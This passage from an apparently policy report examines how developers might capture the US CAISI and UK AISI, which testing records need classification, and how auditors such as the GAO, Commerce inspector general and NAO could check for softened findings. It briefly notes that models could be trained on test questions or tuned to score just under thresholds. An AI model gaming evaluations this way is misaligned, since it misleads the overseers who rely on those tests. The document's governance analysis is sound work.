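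Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that findings "could be altered or muted" in deference to the industry now that CAISI's staff were reporting informally to the White House. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but CAISI publishes so little that an outsider would struggle to find one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, raised a similar concern about Britain in February 2025, warning against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security". She wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry. AISI's later reports on dangerous behaviour by leading models count somewhat against her warning, but the government's partnership with Anthropic is the kind of overlap she wanted to avoid.

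Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. In the summer of 2026 the government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, ten times what it gets, FedScoop reported.

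But CAISI could get more money without moving closer to the president. NIST's June *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) already included a request for an extra $17 million for AI, part of it to expand CAISI's work. Even a well-funded, prominent tester can soften its findings, and prominence would make CAISI's results matter more whether or not they had been softened.

### Which records need to be secret

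All eight kinds of record that a reviewer would ask for are relevant to capture, some much more directly than others. It is more useful to compare what a record reveals about influence with what in it could damage national security.

| Record | Value as evidence of capture | What may need to be classified |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and budget | Background | Very little |
| Staff interests and job moves | Shows a motive, but not what anyone did | Names of staff on loan from intelligence agencies |
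| Agreements with developers | High, if a company can read or delay reports | Arrangements for tests that use secret information |
| Test plans | High, if a test shrank or disappeared | The questions, and the methods for getting dangerous answers |
| Test results | Needed for comparison with later drafts | Working attacks and details of weapons |
| Drafts with developers' comments | Very high | Passages that repeat those attacks or details |
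| Decisions to publish or withhold | Very high | A reason that would itself give away a secret |
| Advice to ministers | High | Passages that draw on intelligence |

The most dangerous material is usually poor evidence of whether developers have captured an institute, since a reviewer can find out why AISI dropped a test without reading its questions. Success rates can often be made public. When AISI reported that OpenAI's models had broken through its hardest simulated network, it published the time and cost of the attack, which the British government evidently thought safe to release.

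If a company objects that a test question was unfair, a reviewer may need to read the question to judge the objection. A list of dropped tests could also reveal which dangers a government cannot measure. These are reasons to restrict particular pages or to let one cleared person read them. The developers' comments, the reasons for changes and the publication decisions can mostly stay unclassified, although officials may still withhold them from a reviewer to protect trade secrets or internal advice.

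Classification can hide capture, but mainly when officials apply it to a whole file because of a few dangerous pages. The American practice of marking each paragraph should prevent this, but it doesn't help outsiders if officials decide, as they did with the testing framework, that no part can be separated from the rest.

### What a company may see that its reviewer may not

The order of 2 June 2026 lets the agencies that run the classified cyber benchmarks share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The White House text does not define "researcher" or specify who decides what is appropriate. The order's final section rules out any right enforceable in court, so a researcher the agencies turned away could not enforce the clause.

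A similar phrase has already proved weak. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Khanna's letter cites reporting that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out both topics.

It is reasonable for the agencies to share an assessment with the developer, because a company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about and may spot a mistake by the testers. The secrecy rules still apply, so the agencies would have to give a classified assessment to cleared employees or write an unclassified version for the rest. But the company could then contest the result, and nobody could check how the agencies responded.

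If a company persuaded the NSA to drop a test, and its model then fell below the threshold for extra scrutiny, the company would know the original assessment, its own objection and the reasons for the change. A foreign reviewer might know only that the model had fallen below the threshold.

One of the better arguments for secrecy is that a test is less useful if a company can train its model on the questions or tune it to score just under the threshold. That is a strong reason to hide questions and thresholds from developers, but a much weaker reason to hide them from an auditor who has no model to sell.

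Developers also have a role in the rest of the process. The order directs the agencies to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers", which could mean that the companies help write the framework or only that they are parties to it. The order also lets developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access. As of August, the administration had not disclosed who had seen the framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

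The imbalance would shrink if an agency had to record which version of each assessment it showed a company and what the company replied, then give the same material to a cleared auditor outside the agency. The agency could also give foreign reviewers any unclassified version written for the company, once the company had agreed to share its trade secrets. The word "researchers" is broad enough for officials to allow this if they wanted to.

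### American overseers with access

A domestic auditor can sometimes read material that a foreign reviewer can't. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the closest such auditor is the department's Office of Inspector General (2026), which has authority over all of the department's programmes and operations, including agreements with outside bodies.

The Commerce Department's inspector general does not appear to have reviewed CAISI. The office's *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026) lists 23 projects, none of which mentions CAISI. The two that deal only with NIST concern manufacturing grants and computer chip subsidies. The latest reports and newly opened audits that the office listed in early November 2026 did not include CAISI either. The plan does allow for new projects, and the office considers requests from Congress when choosing them.

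Its past work suggests that it could do the job:

- It audited the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public list of software flaws, and found that NIST had not managed it effectively, according to ExecutiveGov.
- It asked the Census Bureau how it had chosen the sites for a trial census, and reported that it could not verify the choice because the bureau had not documented its reasons.
- It investigated a conflict of interest at the patent office, and an employee there agreed to pay $500,000 to settle the allegations.

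The last two cases are in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). An auditor who can discover that the Census Bureau kept no record of why it chose a town can also discover the same gap if CAISI drops a test without recording why.

The Commerce inspector general's office publishes many of its reports and could use one to give foreign reviewers an unclassified opinion. But its independence is limited, because the president can dismiss an inspector general and an acting official was running the office in March 2026. Its authority also covers only the Commerce Department. The NSA has a separate inspector general, and the White House has none. If senior CAISI officials move to the White House, as an unnamed official said they would, the Commerce inspector general will find it harder to track their decisions.

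The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a wider reach because it can examine CAISI and also follow a programme across several departments. Its recent AI reports cover subjects other than CAISI. In April, GAO (2026) reported to senators on how agencies buy AI, and another GAO report sets out the AI requirements that apply across the government.

GAO often issues a public version of a classified report, so publishing an opinion on CAISI would fit its usual practice. Getting information from the White House would be harder. In 2001, in another dispute about companies' influence on policy, GAO asked which people from industry had met with Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Cheney refused to say, GAO sued, and a judge dismissed the case in 2002, so GAO never got the names through the court.

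Members of Congress can start a GAO review, and they took an interest in the institute early. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee asked NIST how it would avoid funding research hidden by corporate secrecy, according to Focus Technica's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models in "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". A GAO report on CAISI could take the same form.

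### British overseers with access

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is probably the best placed of these bodies. It is independent of the government, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons. It audits departments' accounts and examines whether the departments get value for money, according to the *NAO Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is subject to both kinds of audit.

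The National Audit Office (NAO) published its audit of the whole department's accounts in July 2026. Such an audit can show that AISI spent its money lawfully, but it would not detect a softened finding. None of the newest items on the NAO's *Science and innovation* page, which lists the audit, is a study of AISI. A value-for-money study could examine whether the public gets independent evaluations in return for AISI's budget. The law stops the NAO from questioning the merits of government policy, but whether a tester gave in to a company is a question about how AISI carries out that policy.

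The NAO has a legal right to the documents it reasonably needs, and it publishes its value-for-money reports, so foreign reviewers could use its opinion without seeing the files. But AISI might need American consent before showing the auditors material from the NSA.

Parliamentary committees can question AISI's directors and ministers, and the business and science committees have both received letters about its work. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows how persistent committees can be. After the committee reported on the use of AI in government, the department's top official had to send it new delivery dates for five of its recommendations. That inquiry concerned how departments use AI, not whether AISI tests it independently. Ordinary committees also do most of their work in public and depend on ministers for sensitive papers, so they can demand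 an explanation more easily than they can check it against secret records.

The Intelligence and Security Committee is the exception, because its members can read highly classified material. It mainly oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and examines other security work only under an agreement with the Prime Minister. It could therefore examine GCHQ's part in a joint test more easily than AISI's. The Prime Minister sees its reports first and can have sensitive passages removed, but the published version must include a notice that material was removed. The same rule would be useful in any open opinion on AISI.

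### Passing a question through an auditor

A visiting foreign team cannot instruct any of these bodies, so it would need AISI, a committee or the auditor itself to arrange the cooperation in advance. Suppose the team draws 20 sealed evaluations at random, and five turn out to be classified. It could ask the NAO how many of the five conclusions became milder after a developer commented, and for how many of those changes AISI had recorded a technical reason. If the NAO answered that two became milder and AISI had recorded a reason for one, the team would know that the other change needed explaining. Officials could check such a short answer for secrets much more easily than a long report.

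The team would rely on the auditor's competence as well as its honesty. An accountant can see that a reason for the secrecy is on file, but she may not be able to judge whether it is a good one. The NAO could hire a cleared specialist, though many suitable people have worked for the same AI companies. British auditors may also be reluctant to embarrass a British institute in front of foreigners. But their budget and access to files do not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are more independent of those companies than AISI is.
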